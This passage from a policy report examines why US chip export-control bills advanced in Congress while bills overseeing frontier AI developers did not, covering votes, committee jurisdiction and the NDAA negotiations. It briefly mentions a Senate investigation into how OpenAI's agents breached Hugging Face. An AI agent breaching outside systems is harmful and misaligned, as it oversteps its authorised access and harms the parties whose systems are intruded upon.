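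| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | December 2024 | – | – | – | Expired January 2025 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025 | – | – | – | Pending |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | – | – | – | Pending; a sponsor is revising it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | – | – | – | Pending |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | – | – | – | Pending |

### Votes on the export bills

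The Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate the use of controlled chips over a network, has the strongest voting record. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It needed 261 votes under the suspension procedure. *HR 2683 Passes in House* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reports that all 22 opponents were Republicans. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the Senate has not passed it.

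The House passed the bill by large majorities in two successive Congresses, but BIS gained no new power. The earlier version passed in September 2024 and expired when that Congress ended without Senate action. In the 2026 debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Rhode Island Democrat Gabe Amo reminded members that they had already passed the measure once and argued that it had become more urgent because Trump had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it.

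The Senate has passed one export bill on its own, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, in May 2026. The bill, from Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Mark Warner, would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to the news report *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report. The bill would give investigators more leads without changing which exports are legal, so an administration that wanted to keep allowing H200 sales to China could accept it.

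The three bills now headed for the defence bill had less support on record. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would have Congress review chip sales. Roll Call reported that Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia, both Republicans, voted no, and Darrell Issa voted present. But members split along party lines over Amo's amendment declaring that H200 sales to China, which Trump had just allowed, endanger national security, and the Republican majority defeated it. The committee had not held a markup on Gregory Meeks's separate bill to ban those sales.

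Rep. Bill Huizenga's office reports in *UNANIMOUS* that the committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 on 26 March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that carrying out the bill would cost $12 million through 2031. The committee passed the MATCH Act, which concerns foreign chipmaking tools, 36–8 on 22 April.

None of the three appears to have passed the House as a standalone bill. The Lobby's *MATCH Act* listed that bill as awaiting a House vote after committee approval, and *H.R. 3447 — Chip Security Act*, from the forecasting site 535.fyi, put the Chip Security Act at the same stage in June. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, mentions no separate floor vote on any of them. By mid-July, members were already moving to add all three to the defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces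 US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, so the sponsors had less need of separate votes.

The Remote Access Security Act is the only one of the six main export bills that the House has passed, but it is not among the three that leaders cleared. Progress through the ordinary stages evidently did not decide which bills went into the defence bill. OVERWATCH's new provisions on remote access keep some of the Act's purpose.

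Two other export bills advanced and then failed. The ENFORCE Act of 2024 would have given BIS clearer authority to control exports of AI models as well as chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–3, but it never reached the floor. The GAIN AI Act came closer, passing the Senate 77–20 in October 2025 as part of a defence bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). The House had passed its own version of the defence bill the month before without GAIN AI, the Chip Security Act or the Remote Access Security Act, according to Akin Gump's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). Negotiators then left GAIN AI out of the final text.

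### What Congress enacted

In August 2025 Trump signed the Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act. It requires the Commerce Department to report to Congress each year on applications to export controlled goods to blacklisted companies in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The report must identify the applicant and the buyer, describe the goods, estimate their value and give the department's decision.

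This law gives Congress some of the licence information that OVERWATCH would provide, but later and for fewer buyers. Members may learn of a licence many months after BIS grants it, while under OVERWATCH they would learn of it 30 days before. The law covers only companies on certain BIS blacklists. Tencent is on a separate Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, so the annual report would probably omit the licences for its 150,000 chips.

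The fiscal 2026 defence bill, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, included limits on American investment in Chinese companies (Mondaq, *FY26 NDAA*). The Treasury Department has 450 days, until March 2027, to write the required rules. These must prohibit some investments in companies working on advanced chips, AI and other sensitive technologies, and require investors to report others. The law gives a statutory basis to a similar programme that President Biden created by executive order in 2023.

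The Treasury rules that carried out Biden's order took effect in January 2025. They bar Americans from certain investments in a Chinese developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and require them to report some investments when the model used more than 10^23. Federal law therefore already contains a binding compute threshold at a tenth of the level in the Senate's oversight bills. But the rules cover American investment in Chinese AI companies and place no duty on an American company for training a model at home.

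Congress also raised BIS's funding from $191 million to $235 million in the January 2026 funding package, including money reserved for enforcing the chip restrictions. BIS can spend this on investigators without first writing a rule, so it may affect smuggling before the other two measures have any effect. The increase lasts only as long as Congress renews it each year.

None of these measures limits which chips American companies may sell to China, so the executive branch was still setting those rules at the start of December 2026.

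### AI provisions that do not oversee developers

Congress has enacted many provisions that mention AI, including some that resemble domestic oversight, but most direct the government's own work. The fiscal 2026 defence law requires the Defense Department to set up a committee on the future of AI, including systems that could match people at most intellectual tasks. The department must also write security requirements for the AI it buys. Only developers that want to sell AI to the department have to meet those requirements.

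The House's version of the FY 2027 defence bill contains an incident-reporting programme that would track problems with AI systems across the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The FRONTIER Act would instead require developers to report incidents. Under the defence provision, an event like the Hugging Face breach would be reportable only if it involved the department's systems.

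Bills on research and voluntary standards have moved through committee easily. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for the AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act, which would have NIST write voluntary guidelines to help agencies prepare data for training models. It was one of ten AI bills the committee took up at that markup. Members can support the bill without deciding whether the government should supervise OpenAI or Google.

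The House Foreign Affairs Committee also approved, 43–0, a frontier-model bill against foreign adversaries that extract the key technical features of closed American models. The bill treats developers as potential victims of theft. It could make models harder to copy, but it would not give the government any information about whether they were safe.

Congress has imposed binding duties on technology companies to prevent some kinds of harm. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires online platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate Judiciary Committee has also approved the GUARD Act, on minors' use of companion chatbots. Both measures respond to harms that people have already suffered and that voters can easily picture. The oversight bills that have not received a vote mainly concern catastrophic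 risks.

### How much do the votes prove?

Members introduced more than 16,000 bills and joint resolutions in the Congress of 2023–2024, and 274 of them, less than 2%, became law. The failure of any one domestic oversight bill therefore needs no special explanation. But the official count understates what Congress enacts, because it leaves out bills whose text passes inside another bill. If the defence bill becomes law with the three export measures in it, a count of enacted bills could still record all three as failures.

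Committee approval improves a bill's chances of becoming law less than a vote such as 42–0 might suggest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved all 22 bills listed in its *4/22/2026 Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026), including the MATCH Act. The subjects ranged from higher fines for export violations to a report on threats to Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Ten bills drew no opposing votes, and only two drew more than the eight cast against the MATCH Act. A committee chair seldom calls up a bill that is likely to lose, so approval mostly reflects the chair's choice of which bills to advance.

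In June 2026, the forecasting site 535.fyi gave the Chip Security Act a 17% chance of reaching the House floor, a better than 99% chance of passing if it got there, and a 58% chance of surviving the remaining stages. Multiplied together, these give the bill about a 10% chance of becoming law. The site is anonymous and its model is hard to check, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But reaching the floor was indeed the main obstacle, since House leaders had to find time for the bill and had little doubt that it would pass.

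The defence bill removes that obstacle. On 3 December, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the export measures would pass at up to 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). He was answering a different question from the June forecast, and his group campaigns on AI policy. His estimate may already be too low, because it appeared before the news that the last committee chair had approved the measures.

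The committee votes in the table also all come from House Foreign Affairs, so they are weak evidence about Congress as a whole. The House vote on remote access and the Senate's approval of the whistleblower bill are better evidence, because members outside that committee had to support or at least tolerate those bills. No domestic oversight bill has come before the full House or Senate for approval.

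Timing could explain some of the difference. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act were little more than four months old at the start of December, and an election campaign had taken up part of that time. The Chip Security Act took ten months to get a committee vote, but the other export bills moved much faster. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Remote Access Security Act two days after its introduction, according to AIP's *Remote Access Security Act of 2025*. It approved the MATCH Act in 20 days and OVERWATCH in about five weeks. The AI Risk Evaluation Act had been before the Senate Commerce Committee for 14 months, so its age does not explain why the committee has not voted on it.

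The clearest remaining difference is that there is an agreement to include three export bills in the defence bill, which Congress passes every year, while no domestic oversight bill has reached that stage. If Congress enacts the defence bill as cleared, binding limits on chip sales will become law before any committee has voted on comparable duties for frontier developers. If the bill fails or negotiators remove the chip provisions, progress on export legislation will be limited to committee approvals, one bill passed by each chamber and the minor laws already in force.

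## Which committees control each kind of bill?

House rules explicitly assign export controls to the Foreign Affairs Committee, so it held all the committee votes on the main export bills. Senate rules assign export controls to the Banking Committee. Neither chamber's rules mention artificial intelligence, so a bill on frontier models may go to any of several committees, depending largely on how its sponsors write it.

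Export bills therefore have a clearer route through Congress, but this explains only part of their lead. In the Senate, a bill of either kind normally goes to one committee, whose chair can block it by never scheduling a markup.

### How referral works

In each chamber a nonpartisan official, the parliamentarian, decides where new bills go. The Senate sends a bill to the committee that handles the bill's main subject, usually the one that takes up the most space in the text, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate* (2021). Two committees can share a bill, but this is rare and ordinarily requires every senator's consent. If committees disagree over which should get a bill, the presiding officer decides without debate, and that decision can be appealed, under the *Standing Rules of the Senate*.

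The House sends a bill to every committee with jurisdiction over any part of it, and names one of them the primary committee. Once the primary committee has finished, the Speaker usually sets a deadline for the others. The Speaker rarely sets one for the primary committee, and the House generally defers to its decision whether to send the bill to the floor (Congressional Research Service, *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House*, 2020).

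A House committee that receives a bill also gains a claim to later bills of the same type, even if the first referral was a mistake that nobody corrected. The committee where a law originated is presumed to handle bills that amend it. ECRA began as a Foreign Affairs bill, so that committee has a strong claim to bills amending it. No committee has a similar claim to frontier AI bills, because there is no statute to amend.

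The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists eight Senate and seven House committees with a role in AI policy in its *AI Primer for Congress* (2025). The table shows how jurisdiction is divided where it matters most for these bills.

| Subject | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls and BIS | Banking | Foreign Affairs |
| Technology policy, technical standards and consumer protection | Commerce | Science; Energy and Commerce |
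| Courts, liability and crime | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| The Department of Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Homeland Security |
| The Energy Department and its laboratories | Energy and Natural Resources | Science; Energy and Commerce |

A sponsor who wants to make frontier models safer could draft a bill for almost any of these committees except the two in the first row. A bill that lets victims sue would probably go to Judiciary, and one that has NIST write standards would probably go to Senate Commerce or House Science. Hawley and Blumenthal developed their 2023 licensing framework in a Judiciary subcommittee. The Future of Life Institute's guide puts the Romney bill of 2024 under Homeland Security, although the bill would have created its review office in the Commerce Department. According to the guide, the committee "advanced" the bill, but no committee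 vote was reported.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced their versions of the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House version went to Foreign Affairs, where Huizenga is a member, and the committee approved it ten months later. Cotton's version went to Senate Banking, where he is not a member. The committee had not voted on it by early December 2026, nearly 19 months after he introduced it.

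Senate Banking had not voted on any of the other main export bills either. It had held the House-passed Remote Access Security Act for almost 11 months. The 2024 version expired in the same committee under a Democratic chair, although the committee had less than four months to act before that Congress ended.

The export bills waited for a markup even though they had supporters on the Senate Banking Committee. Jim Banks and Pete Ricketts, the Republicans behind the Senate versions of OVERWATCH and SAFE Chips, are both members, and Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, co-sponsored the GAIN AI Act. But scheduling a markup was up to the chair, Tim Scott of South Carolina. He has since cleared three of the export bills for inclusion in the defence bill.

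One smaller bill did pass the Senate: the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers. Its sponsors, Mike Rounds and Mark Warner, both sit on the Senate Banking Committee.

Committees also compete over export controls when they investigate. In November 2026, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on House Intelligence, protested that the committee's Republican chair had left it out of interviews with Nvidia's chief executive and general counsel. He said Intelligence was "uniquely positioned" to ask how Nvidia's chips had reached China (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). The dispute was over who could question witnesses and did not affect which committee could vote on an export bill.

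### The Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill of September 2025 would have the Energy Secretary test frontier models. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, according to the bill's official text, although Energy and Natural Resources might seem the obvious choice because it oversees the Energy Department's laboratories.

The parliamentarian does not publish reasons, but the decision fits the Senate's rule, which assigns bills by their main subject, not by the agency that would carry them out. The bill deals mostly with AI developers and the testing of their models, and Senate Commerce handles technology policy. The Senate had already sent Commerce an AI accountability bill that John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced in 2023, according to the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2023).

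Neither Hawley nor Blumenthal sits on Senate Commerce, so the referral left them without a direct say in whether the committee takes up their Risk Evaluation Act. In March 2026, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who chairs one of the committee's subcommittees, became a co-sponsor. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that she might have enough influence to get the bill considered, though opposition from the AI industry could still stop it. As of June, she was the only one of the committee's 28 members to have co-sponsored the bill, according to LegisLetter.

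Hawley could still investigate AI companies from another committee. Congress distinguishes between legislative jurisdiction (the power to receive bills and send them to the floor) and oversight jurisdiction (the power to hold hearings and conduct investigations). Bill referrals don't determine which committees may investigate a subject, and some committees interpret their oversight role very broadly. Hawley leads a Homeland Security subcommittee responsible for disaster management. In September 2026 he used that position to open an investigation into how OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.

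His subcommittee can ask OpenAI for records and question its executives in public, and what it learns could strengthen the case for the Risk Evaluation Act. The subcommittee cannot amend the bill or vote on it, because the bill was referred only to Senate Commerce. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs Commerce, decides whether to hold the markup.

A committee doesn't need control of a bill to hold a hearing, so many committees hold hearings on the same questions. On 10 September 2025, a Senate Commerce subcommittee examined the Trump administration's national AI plan (Senate Commerce Committee, *AI've Got a Plan*, 2026). Eight days later, a House Judiciary subcommittee discussed a nationwide AI strategy (House Judiciary Committee, *AI at a Crossroads*, 2026). In January 2026, a House Science subcommittee questioned the White House science adviser about the administration's plan.

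In April a House Oversight subcommittee held its own roundtable. Members asked about federal employees' use of chatbots, sexual deepfakes, military AI, energy use and whether the AI race might destroy humanity, according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, told the meeting he had no faith in Congress to adopt sensible safeguards. Sessions like this inform members and give them publicity, but they don't lead to a vote unless a committee with legislative jurisdiction takes up a bill.

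### Forums, a roadmap and a task force

Congressional leaders have tried several times to coordinate the committees' work on AI. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine closed AI Insight Forums in 2023, where senators from any committee could hear from technology executives, researchers and advocates. The first took place on 13 September, five days after Hawley and Blumenthal announced their framework. Schumer aimed to pass bipartisan legislation within a year, according to AP's *Tech titans have 'a very civilized discussion' with senators on artificial intelligence*.

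The forums brought senators together to learn about AI, but they had no power to write or approve a bill. In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap of recommendations, most of which encouraged the existing committees to develop legislation on particular subjects. The roadmap set no deadline for the committees.

The roadmap's best-known recommendation was to raise AI spending to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026) correctly gives this as an annual figure, for non-defence work, while an Associated Press article carried by WFTV describes it as spending over three years.

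Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, who run a research group on AI policy, blame the secrecy of the forums for part of what followed. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they argue that neither the press nor the public could judge what executives told senators or understand why Congress needed to act, and they object that the Senate never released a full record. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations.

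The complaint about accountability is sound, but secrecy probably did not decide the outcome. Hawley and Blumenthal held public hearings on AI in the same year, and Altman's testimony in May 2023 received wide coverage, but their licensing plan did not become law either.

In 2024 the House formed a bipartisan AI task force, led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, with 12 members from each party. In December it published 89 recommendations. It favoured an incremental approach in which existing regulators would handle AI within their own fields, such as medicine or finance. This suited the existing committees because each could keep the part of AI closest to its usual work. The approach was less useful for frontier models, which have no regulator of their own.

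The task force ended with that Congress. House Democrats set up their own commission in December 2025 and promised "key roles" to their former task force members, according to Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025). The senior Democrats on the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee became co-chairs because of their committee posts. This gave the two committees a stake in the commission's work, but the commission had no Republican members and could not mark up bills.

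Warner and Rounds proposed a different kind of commission in March 2026, which Congress would have to pass a law to create. It would deal mainly with jobs and the economy. Ten members of Congress would choose outside experts and colleagues from several committees to join them, and the group would recommend legislation within 13 months, according to FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking*.

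### A committee for AI

By September 2026, some Democrats wanted something more permanent. Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked Senate leaders for a bipartisan select committee with subpoena power and a duty to recommend legislation, according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. A chamber creates a select committee for a particular purpose, in addition to its regular committees.

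Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar request two weeks later. He argued that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" and that task forces and caucuses could not replace a lasting institution with its own expertise (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). He did not specify the committee's membership or propose a detailed jurisdiction.

After the November elections, John Hickenlooper of Colorado told both candidates for Democratic leader that Congress had made too little progress since the forums and that he wanted a select committee to consolidate the discussion. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer, preferred a joint committee of the House and Senate because AI "covers so many different areas". Lau and colleagues reported that Schumer won the leadership vote on 1 December and had not taken a position on Van Hollen's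 idea.

Cruz said that taking AI away from Commerce and other committees "makes no sense". The Democrats preparing to lead committees in January were also cautious. Ron Wyden, due to chair Finance, wanted to see the details, and Bernie Sanders, expected to chair the committee on health, education and labour, did not endorse the plan. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel. Lau and colleagues, citing Semafor, reported that by November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against such a panel to protect their jurisdictions.

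These chairs have an obvious interest in keeping their power. They also have a reasonable practical argument that their committees already have staff and experience, while a new committee would have to hire people and agree on its rules before it could draft anything. Ordinary members have less power to protect. Hickenlooper and Luján, for example, belong to Senate Commerce, the committee with the most to lose, but they do not control its agenda.

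Most of the proposals would leave control of these bills with the existing committees. Luján said his committee would "complement, not displace" them, and Van Hollen made the same promise about his. Most Senate select committees have no legislative jurisdiction. If the new committee also had none, it could hold hearings and recommend a bill, but Senate Commerce or another existing committee would still decide whether to vote on it. Sponsors who promise not to displace the existing committees will meet less resistance, but those committees will still be able to block bills.

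Congress has occasionally given select committees power over legislation. The Senate did so when it created its Intelligence Committee in 1976. In 2002 the House set up a select committee to assemble a bill creating the Department of Homeland Security, after the regular committees had made their recommendations, and Congress passed the law that November. House leaders and President Bush already wanted a bill and used the committee to finish it quickly. A select committee on AI would have a harder job if leaders created it before agreeing on what to pass.

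The House China Select Committee has no legislative power and cannot hold markups, but it published and promoted the House version of the Chip Security Act. This helped the bill advance because the Foreign Affairs Committee was willing to take it up.

### How much does the division explain?

Congress can pass major legislation even when several committees share jurisdiction, as it did with highway laws in 2015 and 2021. In the House, one committee handles road construction, another the annual spending, a third the fuel taxes that pay for much of it, and a fourth vehicle safety. Highway laws provide money for every state and expire after a few years, so committees have a reason to settle their differences by a deadline. A bill on frontier models offers members no comparable funding or deadline.

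Division among committees explains even less in the Senate, where the Risk Evaluation Act went only to Commerce. Judiciary and Homeland Security could hold hearings on AI, but they had no formal power to delay the bill. It needed action only from the Commerce chair, just as the Chip Security Act needed action only from the Banking chair. Both bills waited more than a year, and neither received a markup.

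In July 2024, under its Democratic chair Maria Cantwell, Senate Commerce approved the Thune–Klobuchar accountability bill, which concerned AI in high-stakes uses rather than frontier models. It also approved a bill to give the government's AI Safety Institute a permanent basis in law. Both bills were less demanding than the Risk Evaluation Act. The committee has the same jurisdiction now, but party control and the chair's priorities have changed.

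Hawley and Blumenthal's own bills are better evidence that committees matter. About a month after the Risk Evaluation Act, they introduced the GUARD Act, on minors and chatbots. It went to Judiciary, where both men are members, and the committee approved it within about six months. Protecting children is a more popular cause than testing frontier models, so the choice of committee does not fully explain the GUARD Act's progress. But sponsors can press their own committee's chair, and offer support on other business in return, far more easily than they can press another committee's chair.

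That advantage has limits too, since Banks and Ricketts could not get their export bills through Senate Banking. But unlike the oversight bills, the export bills had one willing committee, House Foreign Affairs. It could approve them, establish a record of bipartisan support and settle much of the wording while the Senate did nothing. When leaders began choosing provisions for the defence bill, they had texts that the committee had already amended and approved.

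Divided jurisdiction probably does more harm to broad bills in the House. The sponsors of the Great American AI Act split their June 2026 draft by committee so that the safety provisions wouldn't have to wait for committees that deal with jobs or research. But the split also put the two sides of a bargain in separate bills, so a member who accepted audits in return for research money would have to trust that both would pass.

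Sponsors can reduce the committee problem by recruiting the chair at the start. In September 2026, sources told Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026) that the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027 was the one Klobuchar was negotiating with Cruz and Thune, the majority leader. A senator can also use a procedural objection to place a bill on the Senate's calendar without referral, but the bill would still need floor time, which leaders seldom give to bills that the relevant committee opposes.

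The committee chairs will change in January 2027, even if the committees' jurisdictions stay the same. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce, is in line to lead it again, and Warren is in line to lead Senate Banking. In October, Cantwell published principles for AI that include safety standards, continuous testing and reports of serious failures, according to IBTimes UK. If Commerce approves a frontier-model bill next year under its current jurisdiction, the choice of chair will have mattered more than how subjects are divided among committees.

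## Why did the defence bill drop chip controls in 2025 and take them up in 2026?

In December 2025, negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defence bill, although the Senate had passed it two months earlier. A year later, congressional leaders and committee chairs approved three export bills for inclusion in the next defence bill, but neither chamber appears to have passed any of them.

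The most important difference was the White House, which opposed GAIN AI in 2025 but was contributing text to the AI OVERWATCH Act by November 2026. A scandal around Nvidia and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections probably helped the three bills survive the final negotiations. Neither event explains how the bills got into the Senate's package, because that happened months earlier.

### How an outside bill joins the defence bill

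The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets military policy and authorises defence spending, and Congress has passed one every year for half a century. The fiscal 2026 act was more than 3,000 pages long, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

The House and Senate Armed Services committees write the first drafts of the defence bill. In June 2026 the House committee approved its draft 44–12, and the Senate committee approved its draft 18–9 in closed session, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Neither committee has jurisdiction over export law, so the sponsor of an export bill usually tries to add it to the defence bill later.

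In the House, sponsors file their amendments with the Rules Committee, which decides which ones get a vote. In June 2026 the committee proposed to allow 312 amendments. A sponsor whose amendment is not chosen has little recourse. In 2025 John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, proposed a House counterpart to GAIN AI but could not get a floor vote on it, according to Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips*.

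In the Senate, a provision can join the defence bill with almost no debate. The chair and the senior minority member of Armed Services manage the bill on the floor, where they gather amendments that both parties can accept and offer them together in a manager's amendment. In September 2025 the chair, Roger Wicker of Mississippi, offered a substitute that combined the committee's text with additional provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On the day the Senate passed the bill, he also put forward amendments on behalf of colleagues from both parties. Senators adopted one of these by voice vote, an amendment from Chris Coons on agreements for mapping critical minerals, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex.

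A formal conference committee can then reconcile the House and Senate bills, but in recent years the chairs and senior minority members of the two Armed Services committees have usually negotiated in private instead. They can drop a provision that one chamber has passed or add one that neither has.

By custom, these negotiators also ask permission before including anything in another committee's jurisdiction. For an export bill, they ask the leaders of House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking. Party leaders must also agree. The Armed Services leaders follow this custom because they need the other chairs' cooperation every year, so a single chair can usually keep a provision out.

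Even a popular provision can fail at this stage. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91–6 to make American investors report certain investments in Chinese technology. Patrick McHenry, the North Carolina Republican who then chaired the House Financial Services Committee, opposed the measure, and the negotiators left it out.

Leaders finally bring the agreed text to both chambers, where members can in practice only accept or reject it. The House voted 312–112 for the fiscal 2026 text on 10 December 2025, after substituting it for the text of an unrelated Senate bill, according to Bill Sponsor, another tracker. The Senate accepted it a week later by 77–20. The bill authorised about $901 billion and gave service members a 3.8% pay rise, The Center Square reported. To oppose the loss of GAIN AI, a senator would have had to vote against the whole bill, including the pay rise.

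### The removal of GAIN AI

On 9 October 2025 the Senate passed its defence bill 77–20, including GAIN AI, a provision that would have given American chip buyers priority. The vote covered the whole bill, so it is weak evidence of how hard senators would fight for that one provision.

Negotiators removed GAIN AI amid White House opposition, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Eastland describes a lobbying effort that Nvidia led and the White House backed. The final text, which appeared on 7 December, included neither GAIN AI nor a proposal to override state AI laws. Trump announced on 8 December that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and the House voted on the defence bill on 10 December.

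These dates suggest that the White House cared about GAIN AI because it could have blocked the policy Trump was about to announce. The measure would have made BIS refuse H200 licences whenever American customers were waiting for comparable chips. By the time members of Congress learned of the policy, the defence bill's text could no longer be changed.

The negotiators were willing to restrict other business with China that year. Senate Banking chair Tim Scott secured limits on American investment in Chinese technology, according to Fox Business' *Scott pushes 'aggressive posture against China,' focusing on chips, AI*. The limits came from the same campaign as the measure that McHenry had blocked in 2023. Leaders had dropped a later version from a government funding deal in December 2024. By the third attempt, McHenry had left Congress and Scott, whose committee was responsible, was asking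 for the limits himself. Chip controls could therefore still pass through the defence bill after GAIN AI's removal, but their sponsors needed either a different text or the agreement of the people who could block it.

### The Senate package of July 2026

The three bills had joined the Senate's package by 14 July 2026. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) announced that day that OVERWATCH had been added. Banks' office republished a press report on 15 July that cited several sources as saying the manager's amendment would also contain the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Banks and Elizabeth Warren had led the campaign to add them, and Wicker was managing the defence bill.

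The Senate did not vote on that package in July because a motion to begin debate on the defence bill failed 50–46 on the 14th, ten votes short of the 60 it needed. Democrats cited the war with Iran and the bill's cost, not chips, as their reasons for voting against the motion. In *Chairman Wicker Issues Statement on the NDAA* (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, 2026), the chair complained that the bill "would have included another 86 amendments", half from each party, including provisions on chips and AI.

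Press accounts in November described the three bills as part of "the Senate version", which most likely means the text that the defence bill's managers had assembled. The Senate had apparently not passed its own version by 15 October, because Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's bill on that date. The lack of a Senate-passed version need not have hurt the three bills. The Senate failed to pass its own defence bill in 2021, 2022 and 2024, and each time negotiators worked from the committee's text and the amendments that the bill's managers had collected.

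The House version probably contained none of the three. MeriTalk's account of the bill's technology provisions mentions no chip controls, and in November the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, still spoke of the chip provisions as the Senate's. Brian Mast and Bill Huizenga had filed OVERWATCH and the Chip Security Act as amendments with the House Rules Committee in June, but filing an amendment does not guarantee a vote. The House rejected the proposed terms of debate on 30 June, 198–224, and passed the bill on 22 July. MeriTalk gives the final vote as 219–206, while ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026) gives it as 216–212.

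| | Fiscal 2026 bill (negotiated in 2025) | Fiscal 2027 bill (negotiated in 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Export bills at stake | GAIN AI | OVERWATCH, Chip Security, MATCH |
| Earlier committee votes on the bills | None | 42–2, 42–0 and 36–8 in House Foreign Affairs |
| House defence bill | Did not include GAIN AI | Probably included none of the three |
| Senate defence bill | Passed with GAIN AI, 77–20 | Managers' package held all three; no vote by mid-October |
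| White House | Opposed | Added text to OVERWATCH, commented on MATCH, endorsed neither |
| Result | Negotiators removed it | Leaders and chairs cleared all three |

GAIN AI had a stronger formal position in the Senate than the three bills of 2026, so Senate support does not explain the different outcomes. The lack of a House counterpart does not explain them either, since the 2026 bills apparently lacked one too.

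### What had changed before July

The H200 decision gave Republicans a reason to limit the administration's discretion. Before December 2025, those who wanted strict controls could hope that Trump's officials would keep them. In January 2026, Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told White House AI adviser David Sacks that he would advise the president against selling the H200 to China. Mast dismissed criticism of OVERWATCH as Nvidia's lobbying points, Newsmax reported.

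Sacks had endorsed a post that described the bill as an attempt to limit Trump's authority. The activist Laura Loomer objected that the bill gave "veto power to Congress" and warned that a Democratic House under Jeffries could use that power to approve sales to China or to delay Trump's own restrictions. Jeffries is now about to become Speaker and strongly supports the restrictions.

The sponsors answered this kind of attack by presenting OVERWATCH as Trump's own policy. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours tighter controls on China, said in April that the bill would "codify" his ban on selling Blackwell-class chips. Banks made the same argument in July. Trump has repeatedly said China should not get those chips, so it would be awkward for him to oppose a ban on them.

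The argument is only half right, because OVERWATCH would also add certifications and a 30-day wait to H200 sales. Still, OVERWATCH was less of an obstacle than GAIN AI to a president who wanted to sell the H200. His officials could sign the OVERWATCH certifications and go ahead, whereas GAIN AI would have required Nvidia to certify that no American customer was waiting.

The 2026 bills had also advanced further in the House. GAIN AI had no committee vote, while House Foreign Affairs had approved all three later bills by the end of April. Mast had written OVERWATCH, so the sponsors could count on his permission to include it. The committee had publicly worked through objections to the texts, and Huizenga had filed a softened version of the Chip Security Act.

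Smuggling was already a serious concern before July. When the Senate passed the whistleblower bill in May, its sponsor's office cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with transactions above $100 million, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Those transactions total at least $800 million, or about 27,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. The true number could be much higher, because smugglers try to avoid detection. These reports especially helped the case for the Chip Security Act.

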